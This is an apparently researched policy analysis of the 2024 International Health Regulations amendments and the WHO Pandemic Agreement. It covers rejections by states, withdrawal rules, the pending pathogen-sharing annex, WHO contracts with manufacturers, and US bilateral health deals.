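New Zealand then rejected the amendments too. Foreign Minister Winston Peters announced the decision on 17 March 2026, two days before the country's later deadline, according to *Government rejects WHO pandemic rule changes* (Lynch, 2026). Iran and Slovakia had the same deadline, and unless they also refused, the amendments have bound them since September 2026.

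The eleven states that refused make up under 6% of the parties, but they include the United States, Germany, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, and a mechanism that depends on voluntary money needs rich countries. It is also legally unclear who can join the new committee, which is open to "all States Parties", because a state that has rejected the article creating it presumably cannot sit on it. Germany and Canada could therefore miss the first meeting, where the committee is to settle its own rules. Declaring a pandemic emergency should cause less trouble, because every pandemic emergency is also an ordinary international emergency, and all parties have accepted that level of alert.

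### Could WHO order a lockdown?

US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio jointly announced on 18 July 2025 that the United States rejected the amendments (HHS, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). The government's main objection was that the amended rules would let WHO order lockdowns. WHO members had adopted the amendments by consensus a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in New India Abroad (*US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025).

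The objection is wrong about the text, because the IHR define the "temporary recommendations" that the Director-General issues in an emergency as "non-binding advice". These can include quarantine, vaccination requirements or refusing entry to travellers, but a government can ignore them without breaking the regulations. The amended IHR also keep the clause recognizing each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws, and give WHO no means of enforcing anything inside a country.

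The binding rules on how governments respond mostly limit the restrictions they can impose, and a government would not break the IHR by declining to impose a lockdown. Under Article 43, a state may go further than WHO recommends, but its measures must not restrict travel more than reasonable alternatives that would protect people equally well. A government could therefore conceivably break the IHR by closing its borders too readily. If a state holds up travellers or goods for more than a day, it generally has to give WHO its public health reasons, and WHO may then ask it to reconsider.

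False claims have helped opponents of the amendments. The South Centre (2025), a research organization of developing countries, lists deliberate misinformation about WHO overreach among the pressures surrounding the negotiations. But some of the more careful arguments about sovereignty have merit.

The Director-General makes the final decision on whether an emergency exists, even if the country with the outbreak disagrees, and that country cannot postpone the expert meeting that advises on the decision. A declaration does not require anyone to act, but it can reduce a country's trade and tourism. The Director-General already had this power under the 2005 text, and the amendments extend it to a more serious category of emergency.

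Another concern is about speech. The duty to build the capacity to address misinformation does not require governments to censor anyone, but the text does not define what would satisfy it. Switzerland's reservation seems a proportionate response to that ambiguity, and it let the country accept the rest of the amendments.

New Zealand's government argued more broadly for keeping its options open. It had told its negotiators to make sure the country could opt out of health rules to "preserve domestic flexibility", according to Victoria University of Wellington's *NZ’s rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'* (2026). That article suggests that the concern may partly reflect anger over lockdowns and vaccine mandates, and points out that WHO cannot impose either. The New Zealand College of Public Health Medicine's *NZ’s Rejection Of Amendments To WHO’s International Health Regulations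 Ill-Advised* calls the decision contrary to the national interest. The amendments took away very little flexibility, although it is reasonable for a government to want it.

The best sovereignty argument concerns the opt-out rule rather than WHO's powers. Under that rule, a health minister can bind a country by not answering a letter, and the legislature may never vote. Brazil raised this point when it rejected the amendments, writing that the separation of powers required it to put them before Congress. A country can prevent this by requiring parliamentary approval in its own law, but it may then have to reject rules it supports until parliament votes.

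### Is the United States still bound by the older rules?

After rejecting the 2024 amendments, the United States remained under the earlier text, the IHR of 2005 with the minor amendments of 2014 and 2022. In the rejection letter, its mission in Geneva even cited the ten-month deadline introduced by the 2022 amendments.

If the American withdrawal from WHO is invalid, the United States is still a member of WHO and a party to the IHR, so the IHR's reporting deadlines still apply to it. It must also maintain the older core capacities, subject to a reservation it made on joining. Where a capacity falls under the powers of individual American states, the federal government promised only to pass the obligation on to them with a favourable recommendation.

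If the withdrawal is valid, the answer depends on whether obligations under the IHR end with membership. The WHO Constitution makes regulations binding on "Members", so an American lawyer could argue that a state's obligations end when it leaves the WHO. But a non-member can be a party to the IHR, as the Holy See is. Under Article 64, a non-member that "has become a party" may leave by notifying the Director-General, with effect six months later, and a former member fits that description.

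The United States also accepted the 2005 rules expressly, in a written note, when silence would have been enough. Its use of the procedure for members somewhat weakens this evidence, but the more natural reading is still that the country remains bound by the older version until it gives separate notice under Article 64. The January 2025 notice does not appear to be a notice under the IHR, because it went to the UN Secretary-General and concerned the WHO Constitution.

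The same reasoning applies to Argentina. Its ambassador promised that the country would keep following the IHR, but Argentina had rejected the amended text, so the promise could only have covered the older one. Neither country faces a penalty under the IHR for failing to comply, so which version binds them mostly determines what other governments are entitled to ask of them.

### Easy to refuse, hard to leave

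The opt-out rule gained members quickly. The amendments bound about 180 states less than sixteen months after their adoption, while the Pandemic Agreement had no parties eighteen months after its own. The drawback is that a state can refuse by sending one letter, without giving reasons or getting anyone else's consent.

A government with one narrow complaint about the amendments, like Switzerland's, faces a harder process than one that rejects them all. A reservation to a single provision must be compatible with the purpose of the IHR, and if a third of the other parties object, the matter can go to the Assembly for a vote. The Assembly has no such vote on a complete rejection.

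A rejection sent after the deadline has no legal effect. Suppose Ruritania, the fictional WHO member, said nothing in 2025 and in 2027 elects a government that dislikes the amendments. Only non-members can use the withdrawal clause in Article 64, so Ruritania would have to either leave WHO first, whose Constitution has no exit clause, or persuade the Assembly to change the rules again. On paper, this makes the amendments harder to escape than most treaties, but many of the duties involved are so qualified that the new government could neglect them without clearly breaking the law.

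A state that rejected the amendments can withdraw its rejection at any time. If the United States is still a party to the IHR, a later president could do this by letter, and the amendments would bind the country as soon as WHO received the letter, provided the United States made no new reservations. The next president could not reverse the withdrawal with another letter.

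## Why is the Pandemic Agreement not in force, and how could a party leave it?

The Pandemic Agreement has no parties, and states cannot sign it until they finish the annex on sharing pathogens and benefits (the PABS annex), now due in May 2027. If the treaty enters into force, its parties will have a recognized right to leave it, while most WHO members have no such right to leave WHO itself.

### The last talks, without the United States

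The United States left the negotiations three months before they ended. President Trump's order of 20 January 2025, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025) in the Federal Register, directed the Secretary of State to "cease negotiations" on the Agreement and on the amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR), although the Assembly had already adopted the amendments. Under the order, steps to put either into effect would have "no binding force on the United States". That declaration changed nothing for the Agreement, since a treaty never binds a state that has not ratified it, but the government still had to send WHO a separate rejection of the IHR amendments in July.

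The February 2025 round was the first without American delegates. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025), a briefing from the Global Health Centre in Geneva, describes a more constructive tone in these last talks. Some observers credited the American absence and a sense of urgency as health funding fell. The two explanations are hard to separate because the American decision to leave WHO contributed to both.

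The last dispute was over technology transfer, in particular whether governments should be able to compel companies to share manufacturing know-how in a crisis. One 24-hour session ended on the morning of 12 April without agreement. Negotiators settled the dispute early on 16 April with a footnote defining the phrase "as mutually agreed", which they attached to each mention of technology transfer.

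Matthew Kavanagh, who directs a global health policy centre at Georgetown University, thought finishing the agreement without this US administration might be the "best-case scenario", according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Villarreal (2025), in *Expanding the Core Foundations of Global Health Law through a Pandemic Agreement*, is more worried about the US absence, because US companies have developed up to two-thirds of new vaccines in past decades. They may both be right, since the main text was probably easier to finish without the United States, but an annex that depends on vaccine manufacturers is less useful without US participation.

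### Who abstained, and why

Since negotiators had already agreed on every article, most delegations expected the Assembly to approve the Agreement without a vote, but Slovakia asked for one. On 19 May 2025, in one of the Assembly's two main committees, 124 countries voted in favour by show of hands, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States took no part. Third World Network's *WHO* (2025) reports that another 46 countries were absent and that 83 votes were needed. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the threshold was two-thirds of 124.

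The abstainers were Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Third World Network's list, which it attributes to unnamed sources, has Guatemala instead of Egypt. Egypt seems more likely, because its delegate complained after the count about the vote and a lack of transparency, and the People's Health Movement, an activist network, gives this as Egypt's reason for abstaining.

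Some abstainers thought the Agreement went too far, while others thought it did too little. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said it violated national sovereignty, and his delegation called the text "legally incomplete" without its annex. Third World Network says Slovakia had raised none of its concerns during the years of talks. Italy and Russia also spoke about sovereignty. By contrast, Iran regretted the lack of "binding commitments" on access to medical products, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025). Iran and Paraguay were waiting to see the annex, Bulgaria disliked the process for negotiating it, and Poland had not finished its domestic review.

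An abstention did not necessarily mean opposition. Jamaica welcomed the Agreement that day on behalf of 22 countries in the Americas. The Dutch speaker, Roland Driece, had co-chaired the negotiations until 2024 and was glad they had produced a result, according to *Country After Country Endorse Pandemic Agreement in Enormous Show of Support* (Cullinan, 2025).

On 20 May the full Assembly adopted the Agreement by consensus, which required only that no member object. Neither decision is much evidence of who will ratify, because a vote in Geneva does not bind national parliaments. The US position was clearer, as Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said in a video message to the same Assembly that "we're not going to participate in that."

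### An annex before any signature

Under Article 31 of the text WHO published, states can sign the Agreement only after the Assembly has adopted the PABS annex. The Agreement then enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification (Article 33).

Article 33 requires sixty ratifications, which is less than a third of WHO's membership, and none of the sixty has to be rich or have a vaccine industry. The threshold is therefore fairly easy to reach once signature opens, although Greenup and colleagues expect it could still take years. The European Union may also join, but its ratification would not count in addition to those of its member states.

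The working group missed its first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. Buder found that negotiators thought a special session of the Assembly later that year was unlikely. On 13 November, member states repeated their commitment to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

After the September round, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reported that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Cullinan reports that Tedros, WHO's Director-General, opened the November round by telling negotiators that they did not need "a perfect system for all time".

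### What the postponement bought and cost

When negotiators met in early 2025, they had missed their original deadline of May 2024, and one of the hardest remaining questions was what countries should receive for sharing pathogens. They settled the principles and left the details to the annex. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who co-chaired the final stage, argues that a less ambitious text was better than none because governments can build on it later. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), she also warns that a long negotiation loses the diplomats and health experts who began it. That risk was a good reason to secure the main text in 2025, but it is also a reason to worry about the annex, which has taken another eighteen months. In November 2026, the working group's remaining co-chair proposed that she lead the talks with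 him.

Despite the postponement, Article 12 already commits participating manufacturers to a target of 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO, with at least 10% as a donation. African governments had wanted a larger share but accepted this one as a "positive first step". To lower the target, a government would have to reopen a text that the Assembly has adopted.

The finished parts of the agreement have to wait for the unfinished annex. Negotiators agreed on the article protecting health workers in 2024, for example, but it still binds nobody. Under the adopting resolution, the working group is also to finish the annex before it prepares the treaty's rules of procedure, budget and supply network, so a good deal of administrative work will remain after the annex is finished.

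Opening the main text for signature straight away would have been simpler, but developing countries might then have taken on duties to monitor outbreaks while richer governments lost interest in the annex. The African group still insists that access and benefit-sharing are "two inseparable pillars", and making signature depend on the annex protects that position. Unfortunately, it gives just as much leverage to a government that would be content with no treaty.

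In the briefing by Greenup and colleagues, Gian Luca Burci, the former WHO Legal Counsel, pointed out that the resolution contains no alternative plan and argued that the annex talks should not hold the Agreement "hostage" indefinitely. The Assembly could adopt the annex by a two-thirds vote, and Villarreal suggests that it may be time to reconsider the custom of seeking consensus. But if the outvoted governments were those with large drug industries, they could decline to ratify. The Assembly could instead stop making signature depend on the annex, presumably by adopting a revised text, because the Agreement's amendment procedure needs a conference of parties that does not yet exist.

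### How much would a party have to do?

Many duties in the Agreement use the word "shall", which normally marks a binding obligation, but most of the important ones also contain words that let a government decide how much to do.

| Subject | What each party must do | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak surveillance (Article 4) | Develop and carry out national plans | "subject to the availability of resources" |
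| Animal and environmental health (Article 5) | Take measures to promote it | "that it considers appropriate" |
| Research (Article 9) | Cooperate to build capacity, particularly in developing countries | "as appropriate" |
| Technology transfer (Article 11) | Promote it, or give companies incentives | "as appropriate"; "as mutually agreed" |
| Vaccine purchases (Article 14) | Publish the terms of its contracts | "shall endeavour, as appropriate" |
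| Supplies for other countries (Article 14) | Reserve part of what it buys | "shall consider" |
| Funding (Article 18) | Strengthen it | "to the extent feasible" |

Suppose Ruritania, the fictional WHO member, buys vaccines in a pandemic, considers reserving some for poorer countries and decides against it. It has still complied with Article 14. If it keeps the contract terms secret, it can say that publishing them was not appropriate. Villarreal warns that states could use such phrases as an excuse, and notes that earlier drafts simply required them to disclose information about research funding and purchases. Kavanagh blames rich countries for weakening some key elements into something closer to suggestions.

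Some duties are firmer. Each party must monitor its own preparedness and report periodically on how it is carrying out the Agreement, and WHO must publish those reports. Each must also have a policy on the access conditions it attaches to public money for drug research, although it can choose the conditions. A government that never reported would clearly be in breach. *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (Chatham House, 2025) argues that little is likely to change inside countries without serious planning or budgets. The Agreement requires no particular sum from any party.

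### What if a party does not comply?

A party in breach would face little formal pressure. Under Article 19, the parties are to set up a body to review how states carry out the Agreement, but the body must be "non-adversarial, non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. If Ruritania and a neighbour disagree about what the treaty requires, Article 23 obliges them to seek a peaceful settlement through diplomacy. The dispute can go to arbitration only "if they so agree in writing", so Ruritania could still refuse arbitration once the dispute had begun.

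Article 22 denies WHO's secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a party's laws or policies. It specifically rules out WHO imposing travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. This answers the most common complaint about sovereignty, but a party is still bound by the duties it accepted by ratifying.

Article 25 allows reservations unless they are "incompatible with the object and purpose" of the Agreement. Ruritania could probably exclude the duty to publish contracts and accept the rest. It would have more trouble defending a reservation against the whole PABS annex, because the annex is an integral part of a treaty whose stated objective is "guided by equity". The Agreement does not name anyone to judge such cases, so under the general law of treaties each of the other parties would decide for itself whether to object.

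The other parties also cannot impose much on Ruritania later, because under Article 27 an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. However, the parties may choose an opt-out procedure for technical or administrative annexes, under which an annex would bind any party that did not refuse it within six months.

### Three years at first, then one

A party may give notice of withdrawal any time from two years after the Agreement enters into force for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice. Article 30 does not require the party to give reasons, obtain anyone's consent or pay its debts first.

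Say that enough states have ratified by late 2028 and Ruritania deposits its own ratification on 2 December. The dates would run as follows:

- **1 January 2029.** The Agreement enters into force for Ruritania.
- **1 January 2031.** Ruritania can give notice for the first time.
- **1 January 2032.** If it gave notice on that first day, its obligations under the Agreement end.

The two-year bar matters most when a new government takes office soon after ratification. A government elected in mid-2029 on a promise to leave would remain bound for about two and a half years, which might be most of its term. The bar applies only once, so if Ruritania were still a party in 2040, a new government could leave one year after giving notice, the same period that the United States reserved for leaving WHO in 1948.

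The earliest parties might be able to give notice of withdrawal before the review body has done any work. Their first conference may take place up to a year after the Agreement enters into force. They are to approve the body only at their second conference, and they have not yet set a date for it.

Leaving the Agreement would also mean leaving the PABS annex, since Article 30 offers no way to withdraw from one part alone. Ruritania would keep any duties it has under other international law, such as the IHR.

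Being a party to the Agreement is separate from being a member of WHO. The Agreement is open to "All States", so the United States could ratify it while staying out of WHO. A party that left WHO would still be bound by the Agreement until it gave notice under Article 30. A government that wanted no commitments would have to end its obligations under the WHO Constitution, the IHR and the Agreement separately.

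### The tobacco treaty of 2003

The Pandemic Agreement is only the second treaty of its kind that the Assembly has adopted (Finch, *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*). The first was the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which commits its parties to measures such as health warnings on cigarette packets. Its withdrawal clause has the same two periods as the Pandemic Agreement's, two years and then one. No party withdrew in the convention's first twenty years in force, so an easy exit does not by itself make states leave, though a tobacco treaty may never have given governments much reason to. The tobacco treaty is stricter than the Pandemic Agreement in one respect, because it forbids all reservations.

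The tobacco treaty also progressed much faster. The Assembly adopted it on 21 May 2003, and states could sign from 16 June. It needed 40 ratifications and entered into force on 27 February 2005, 21 months after adoption. The Pandemic Agreement will be 21 months old in February 2027, when its negotiators will still be working on the annex. If signature opened in June 2027 and ratification took as long as it did for the tobacco treaty, the Agreement would enter into force in early 2029, but it needs 60 ratifications rather than 40.

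The negotiators of the tobacco treaty also postponed a difficult subject, leaving detailed rules on cigarette smuggling to a protocol, a separate treaty that parties to the main one could join later. States adopted that protocol in 2012, and it took effect in 2018, thirteen years after the main treaty. The Pandemic Agreement also allows protocols, so its negotiators could have tried the same approach. The compromise would have been harder for them, because one group of countries had made the postponed subject a condition for accepting the rest of the agreement, which was not the case with the smuggling rules.

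The United States signed the tobacco treaty in May 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate, which must consent before the country can ratify it. The United States is still a signatory but is not bound by the treaty's obligations, so it has never needed the withdrawal clause. Argentina signed in 2003 and has not ratified the treaty either.

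## Would contracts with drug makers keep working if a government left?

Although the United States is unlikely to ratify the Pandemic Agreement soon, American companies could still take on duties under it, because Article 12 has manufacturers sign contracts directly with WHO. A company that doesn't sign has no such duties. In principle, a signed contract should remain in force if the company's home government withdraws, but that government could still stop vaccines from leaving the country.

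### From a virus sample to a share of the vaccine

Suppose a hospital laboratory finds an unknown virus in a patient with pneumonia. Under Article 12 of the text WHO published, the laboratory's country would quickly share a physical sample and the virus's genetic sequence through a system that WHO coordinates. A manufacturer would use both to develop a vaccine. If the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, each "participating manufacturer" would owe WHO part of its output under a contract it had signed. The products would go where health risk and need were greatest, with particular attention to developing countries.

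WHO's 20% is a share of the company's "real time production" for that pathogen. The company donates at least half of that share and reserves the rest for WHO at "affordable prices".

Suppose a company in Ruritania makes 100 million doses of a pandemic vaccine, 10 million a month. WHO receives 10 million doses free and can buy another 10 million. Because WHO gets its share as the vaccine is produced, about a million free doses should arrive each month, while other buyers are still waiting for theirs. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO collected donations case by case, after paying countries had received their orders or found that they had doses to spare.

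The free doses are more certain than the ones WHO would pay for. Article 12 describes the 20% only as a target, and it allows "flexibility" on the paid part according to each company's nature and capacity. WHO would also need the money to buy those doses. If each dose cost $5, for example, the second 10 million would cost $50 million.

For an international emergency short of a pandemic, the annex must include options for access to products, but Article 12 gives no percentage. The annex must also define "participating manufacturer", and until it does, nobody can say which companies would have obligations.

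### Who owes the doses after a withdrawal?

If Ruritania ratified the Agreement and later withdrew, its own obligations would end a year after its notice. The company's obligations would continue, because its contract is with WHO, not with Ruritania. WHO could still ask the company for the 20 million doses. It could do the same if Ruritania had never joined, since Article 12 does not limit participation to companies from countries that are parties. The annex could add such a limit, but it would be strange for negotiators to want one when so many of the likely manufacturers are American.

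Companies also have different reasons from governments for keeping a promise. An election does not change a company's management, and a company that breaks a contract may have to pay damages and may lose access to future samples.

Still, contracts can make up for the absence of only a few governments. Companies have no reason to sign unless other countries keep sharing pathogens, and the annex has no effect until enough governments ratify the Agreement.

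### Fifteen years of influenza contracts

WHO already runs an arrangement like this for influenza without a treaty. In 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework as a non-binding resolution, but the contracts that companies sign under it are binding. According to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022), the framework covers H5N1 bird flu and other influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal flu or any other pathogen.

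When a laboratory in WHO's influenza network sends a virus sample to a company or university outside the network, the shipment includes a notice instructing the recipient to sign a contract with WHO, and a public online system records the transfer. Manufacturers choose what to give under the contract from a list that includes vaccines, antiviral drugs, test kits and technology licences. WHO's model contract names only two parties, "WHO and Recipient".

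WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 15 contracts with makers of vaccines and antivirals, including five multinationals. Two large diagnostics companies and 76 academic and research institutions have also signed. The research institutions do not have to promise benefits, but 29 offered some, mostly training. These counts are undated and probably a little old, since they add up to 93 and WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 contracts.

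According to WHO's 15-year count, the contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 test kits. The vaccine share is close to the minimum donation in Article 12, but the amounts of antivirals and test kits are tiny compared with what the world would need in a pandemic. Manufacturers that use the network also owe WHO an annual payment, described in WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework Partnership Contribution High-level Implementation Plan III*. WHO has collected $350 million from these payments.

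When the US government declared its exit in January 2026, that alone should not have ended American companies' contracts. The government was not a party to them, and the steps it took on leaving concerned its own money, staff and participation. Neither WHO nor the US government appears to have announced that any of the contracts ended, but it is unclear what became of them.

WHO and each manufacturer review their contract at least every four years and renegotiate it if circumstances have changed. A company whose government was hostile to WHO could use the review to quietly ask for weaker terms.

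Nobody knows whether the companies would deliver, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The closest thing to a test is a WHO simulation of an H5N1 pandemic, held in September 2025. WHO's *Simulation exercise for influenza A(H5N1) response* stresses that access to vaccines also depends on regulators, supply chains, financing and each country's readiness, and a contract with a manufacturer covers only part of that.

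Flu vaccine makers depend on the influenza network every year to update their seasonal vaccines, which gives them a lasting reason to stay on good terms with WHO. The new arrangement may lack this advantage, because a company that makes coronavirus vaccines may need nothing from WHO until an outbreak begins, and perhaps not even then if the virus's genetic sequence is already online.

### Two designs for the annex

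According to Third World Network, in July 2026 South Africa presented the "federated model" for the Africa Group, and Spain presented the "hybrid model", now generally known as the European Union's. Buder explains that both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, recognized sequence databases, binding contracts, and a permanent identifier that links each sample to the sequences made from it. They differ over who controls access and when a company has to sign.

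| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data stay | With the country of origin or a regional centre | In databases that WHO recognizes |
| Who can use a sequence | Registered users | Anyone, or registered users only, as the providing country prefers |
| When a manufacturer signs with WHO | Before access | Before access, later or never, as the providing country prefers |
| Sharing outside the system | No; federated access is "the only route" | Yes |

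In the federated model, a user registers once with a central catalogue, which passes each request to the country or region holding the data. The analysis runs there, and only the results leave. A manufacturer must also sign a WHO contract to donate 10% of the resulting products and supply another 10% at cost. According to Cullinan (2026) in *Pandemic Talks*, the proposal answers the complaint that federated queries would be slow by citing a European genomic data project across 22 countries, with claimed response times of 5 to 30 minutes. That is quick enough for a single query, but vaccine developers would probably also want to download the raw sequence and compare it with their own data.

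The European slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), describe a traffic-light system for physical samples, in which the country providing the sample picks the colour. For a green sample, the recipient signs a shipping agreement with safety rules but owes no benefits. For an orange sample, it also commits to signing a WHO contract later. For a red sample, it must sign the contract before it receives anything.

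That choice may be worth less than it seems. If Ruritania insists on red during an outbreak and a neighbour with the same virus picks green, companies will go to the neighbour, and Ruritania will have given up its place in the research for nothing. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* reports that Algeria, speaking for the African countries, made a related complaint in July about models that leave open "parallel channels". Cullinan reports that Algeria rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience" in November.

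Supporters of the hybrid model reply that parallel channels for sharing data exist whatever the annex says. Alexandra Finch, who manages a project for the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, points out that scientists already use GenBank, a database open to anyone without registration, alongside more restricted platforms. She thinks a hybrid system could bring in more benefits, but only with enforceable duties and identifiers for tracking how the data are used. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* calls it technically and legally impossible to impose one set of rules on every pathogen database.

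### Anonymous users and standard contracts

Anonymous access is a particular problem for a system built on contracts, because WHO cannot hold an unidentified user to a contract's terms. *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model* (Muhoozi, 2026) reports that legal experts raised this problem in October and added that anonymous access could weaken biosecurity. Article 12 doesn't settle whether to allow anonymous access. It directs the negotiators to address both "traceability measures and open access to data", so supporters of either can cite it.

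Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026), in *User identification and Contracts indispensable for PABS says developing countries*, describe a growing recognition in July that users must be identifiable and under contract. They write for Third World Network, which wants both requirements.

The other dispute is over who writes the contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, submitted complete draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable duties from the start. Standard contracts like these could become part of the annex, or the annex could set only minimum terms and leave WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. The Assembly's May 2026 decision requires the working group to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", which makes a purely voluntary system hard to defend but arguably fits either option.

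Standard contracts seem more durable. A company can't hold out for a better deal than its competitors got, and WHO, which has been short of money since the United States left, doesn't have to bargain alone with a large drug maker.

The European Union and other industrialized countries object to applying full contractual duties to every user from the earliest research, when nobody knows whether a product will follow. They expect this to slow research, burden small companies and push users out of the system. The industry federation IFPMA similarly warns in its *Statement at the fifth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026) that "stacked" and overlapping obligations could discourage research. IFPMA's *79th World Health Assembly (WHA79)* (2026) points to the industry's own commitments to set products aside, but these are voluntary, and a company can drop them more easily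 than a contract.

Standard contracts are still possible, though the worry about early research is reasonable. The influenza framework uses one model contract for everybody, and it requires much less of a university than of a vaccine maker.

Developing countries are also unwilling to commit to sharing pathogens until they see the contracts. The European Union wants to ensure that countries report and share a dangerous pathogen even when it poses no active risk. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that one delegate said developing countries could not accept a duty to share while developed countries objected to access contracts and early benefits.

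### Should the duty depend on selling the product?

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that works on access to medicines, thinks both models attach the duty to the wrong event. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that tracking the use of a sequence may be technically impractical. Anyone can copy a sequence, and a company may be able to get the same virus from another country or an outside database. The United States is also seeking specimen agreements with individual countries, which could give its companies another source. If the duty depends on use, WHO has to prove where the company got its information.

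Knowledge Ecology International's *IGWG 7* (2026) proposes a clause under which each party would require any manufacturer that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to show that it has a binding access contract with WHO. The requirement would apply even if the manufacturer had used nothing from the shared system.

This criticism seems partly overstated. Under Article 12 as it stands, a participating manufacturer owes a share of its products for "the pathogen causing the pandemic emergency", and WHO does not have to prove that a particular sample was used to develop them. Tracing therefore matters much less once a company has signed. But Love is right about companies that haven't signed. A company that can download the sequence anonymously has little reason to sign, and attaching an identifier to the data doesn't give it one.

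KEI's rule would also keep working fairly well if a government left. Ruritania's regulator would stop asking for the contract, but the Ruritanian company would still need one to sell in the countries that remained. The pressure on the company would depend on which countries those were. If they included the European Union, few large manufacturers would want to lose its market. A group of sixty small countries would have far less leverage.

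The rule's weakness is that it would matter most in the middle of an emergency, because KEI's text covers only products for the specific pathogen. A health minister would then have to keep a working vaccine from the public because its maker had not signed with WHO. Few ministers would do that, and manufacturers know it. The threat would be more credible if it applied to a company's ordinary products before any outbreak. Every party would also have to write the rule into its own law, so the system would again depend on governments keeping their commitments.

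### Export bans, courts and companies that never sign

Suppose Ruritania's new government forbids vaccine exports until everyone at home has had a dose. The company's contract with WHO is still valid, but WHO receives nothing. The Agreement would offer little protection even if Ruritania were still a party, because Articles 12 and 14 don't prohibit export bans. In Article 14, the parties only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary, and Article 12 says only that the annex should "facilitate the manufacture and export" of products.

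Factories in several countries would help. If 40 million of the company's 100 million doses came from a plant abroad, WHO could get all 20 million of its doses there. But that would be half the plant's output, and the host government might have other plans for those doses.

Governments that plan to stay in WHO can also interfere with its contracts. The UK Health Security Agency's *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity* (2023) reserves capacity at the manufacturer Seqirus to make and supply vaccine to the United Kingdom in an influenza pandemic. A manufacturer can plan for both a claim like this and WHO's share as long as production goes well. If output falls short, one customer has to wait, and a government with power over the factory is in a better position than WHO to insist on being supplied first.

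If a company failed to deliver, WHO could take it to court or arbitration, but would probably have to enforce any ruling where the company has its assets, often its home country. A judge there could well accept an export ban as an excuse. Even if WHO won, the money might arrive years after people needed the vaccine. WHO might also hesitate to sue a manufacturer whose products it still wanted.

None of this helps with companies that refuse to sign. Ten manufacturers make 78% of the world's vaccine doses, according to a 2025 WHO report that Healthcare Digital summarizes. WHO could therefore cover most of the supply with a handful of contracts, but a single refusal could leave a large gap.

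The largest companies may also be the hardest to persuade. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, got its best access terms for COVID-19 vaccines from smaller, newer companies and universities, according to *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's COVID-19 Vaccine Development Agreements* (2022). That is probably because they needed the money more. WHO would mostly offer samples and sequences, which a large company may be able to get elsewhere.

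Public research money may give governments more influence over such companies. *Open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), a statement by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, urges governments to start this groundwork while the talks continue. A government that funds early research can make a contract with WHO a condition of the grant, before the company has a vaccine to withhold. But a government that had left WHO could drop that condition from its next grants.

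## Do the United States' bilateral health deals weaken the shared system?

WHO's contracts with drug makers will achieve little if companies can get samples some other way. Since December 2025, the United States has been arranging to get samples directly from other governments through agreements tied to health aid. These deals probably weaken developing countries' position in the talks on the PABS annex, but less than the leaked drafts suggested, because several governments have taken the aid and refused to share samples.

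### The America First Global Health Strategy

Secretary of State Marco Rubio introduced the strategy on 18 September 2025 as a remedy for "inefficient and wasteful" aid programmes (Cullinan, 2026, *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*). The administration had frozen foreign aid that January and then dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had delivered much of it. The strategy instead offers each government a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum sets out how much the United States plans to spend on HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and outbreak detection, and how much the partner government will add from its own budget as American funding declines.

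Kenya signed the first bilateral health deal with the United States on 4 December 2025, and Zambia signed the most recent on 8 October 2026, according to *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list kept by the American consumer group Public Citizen. Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* counts 36 signatories as of 19 November 2026, most of them African. Their memoranda are worth at least $26.7 billion, mostly for 2026 to 2030, excluding Vietnam's, whose figures are not public. Partner governments are to pay roughly 40% of that and the United States the rest, about $16 billion.

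At least eleven countries, all in Africa, had signed a separate agreement on specimen sharing by July 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026). There may be more, because the State Department has published only some of the texts. In March it posted five of the memoranda and took them down days later. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) connects the removal to a New York Times report that Washington had linked Zambia's health aid to access to the country's minerals.

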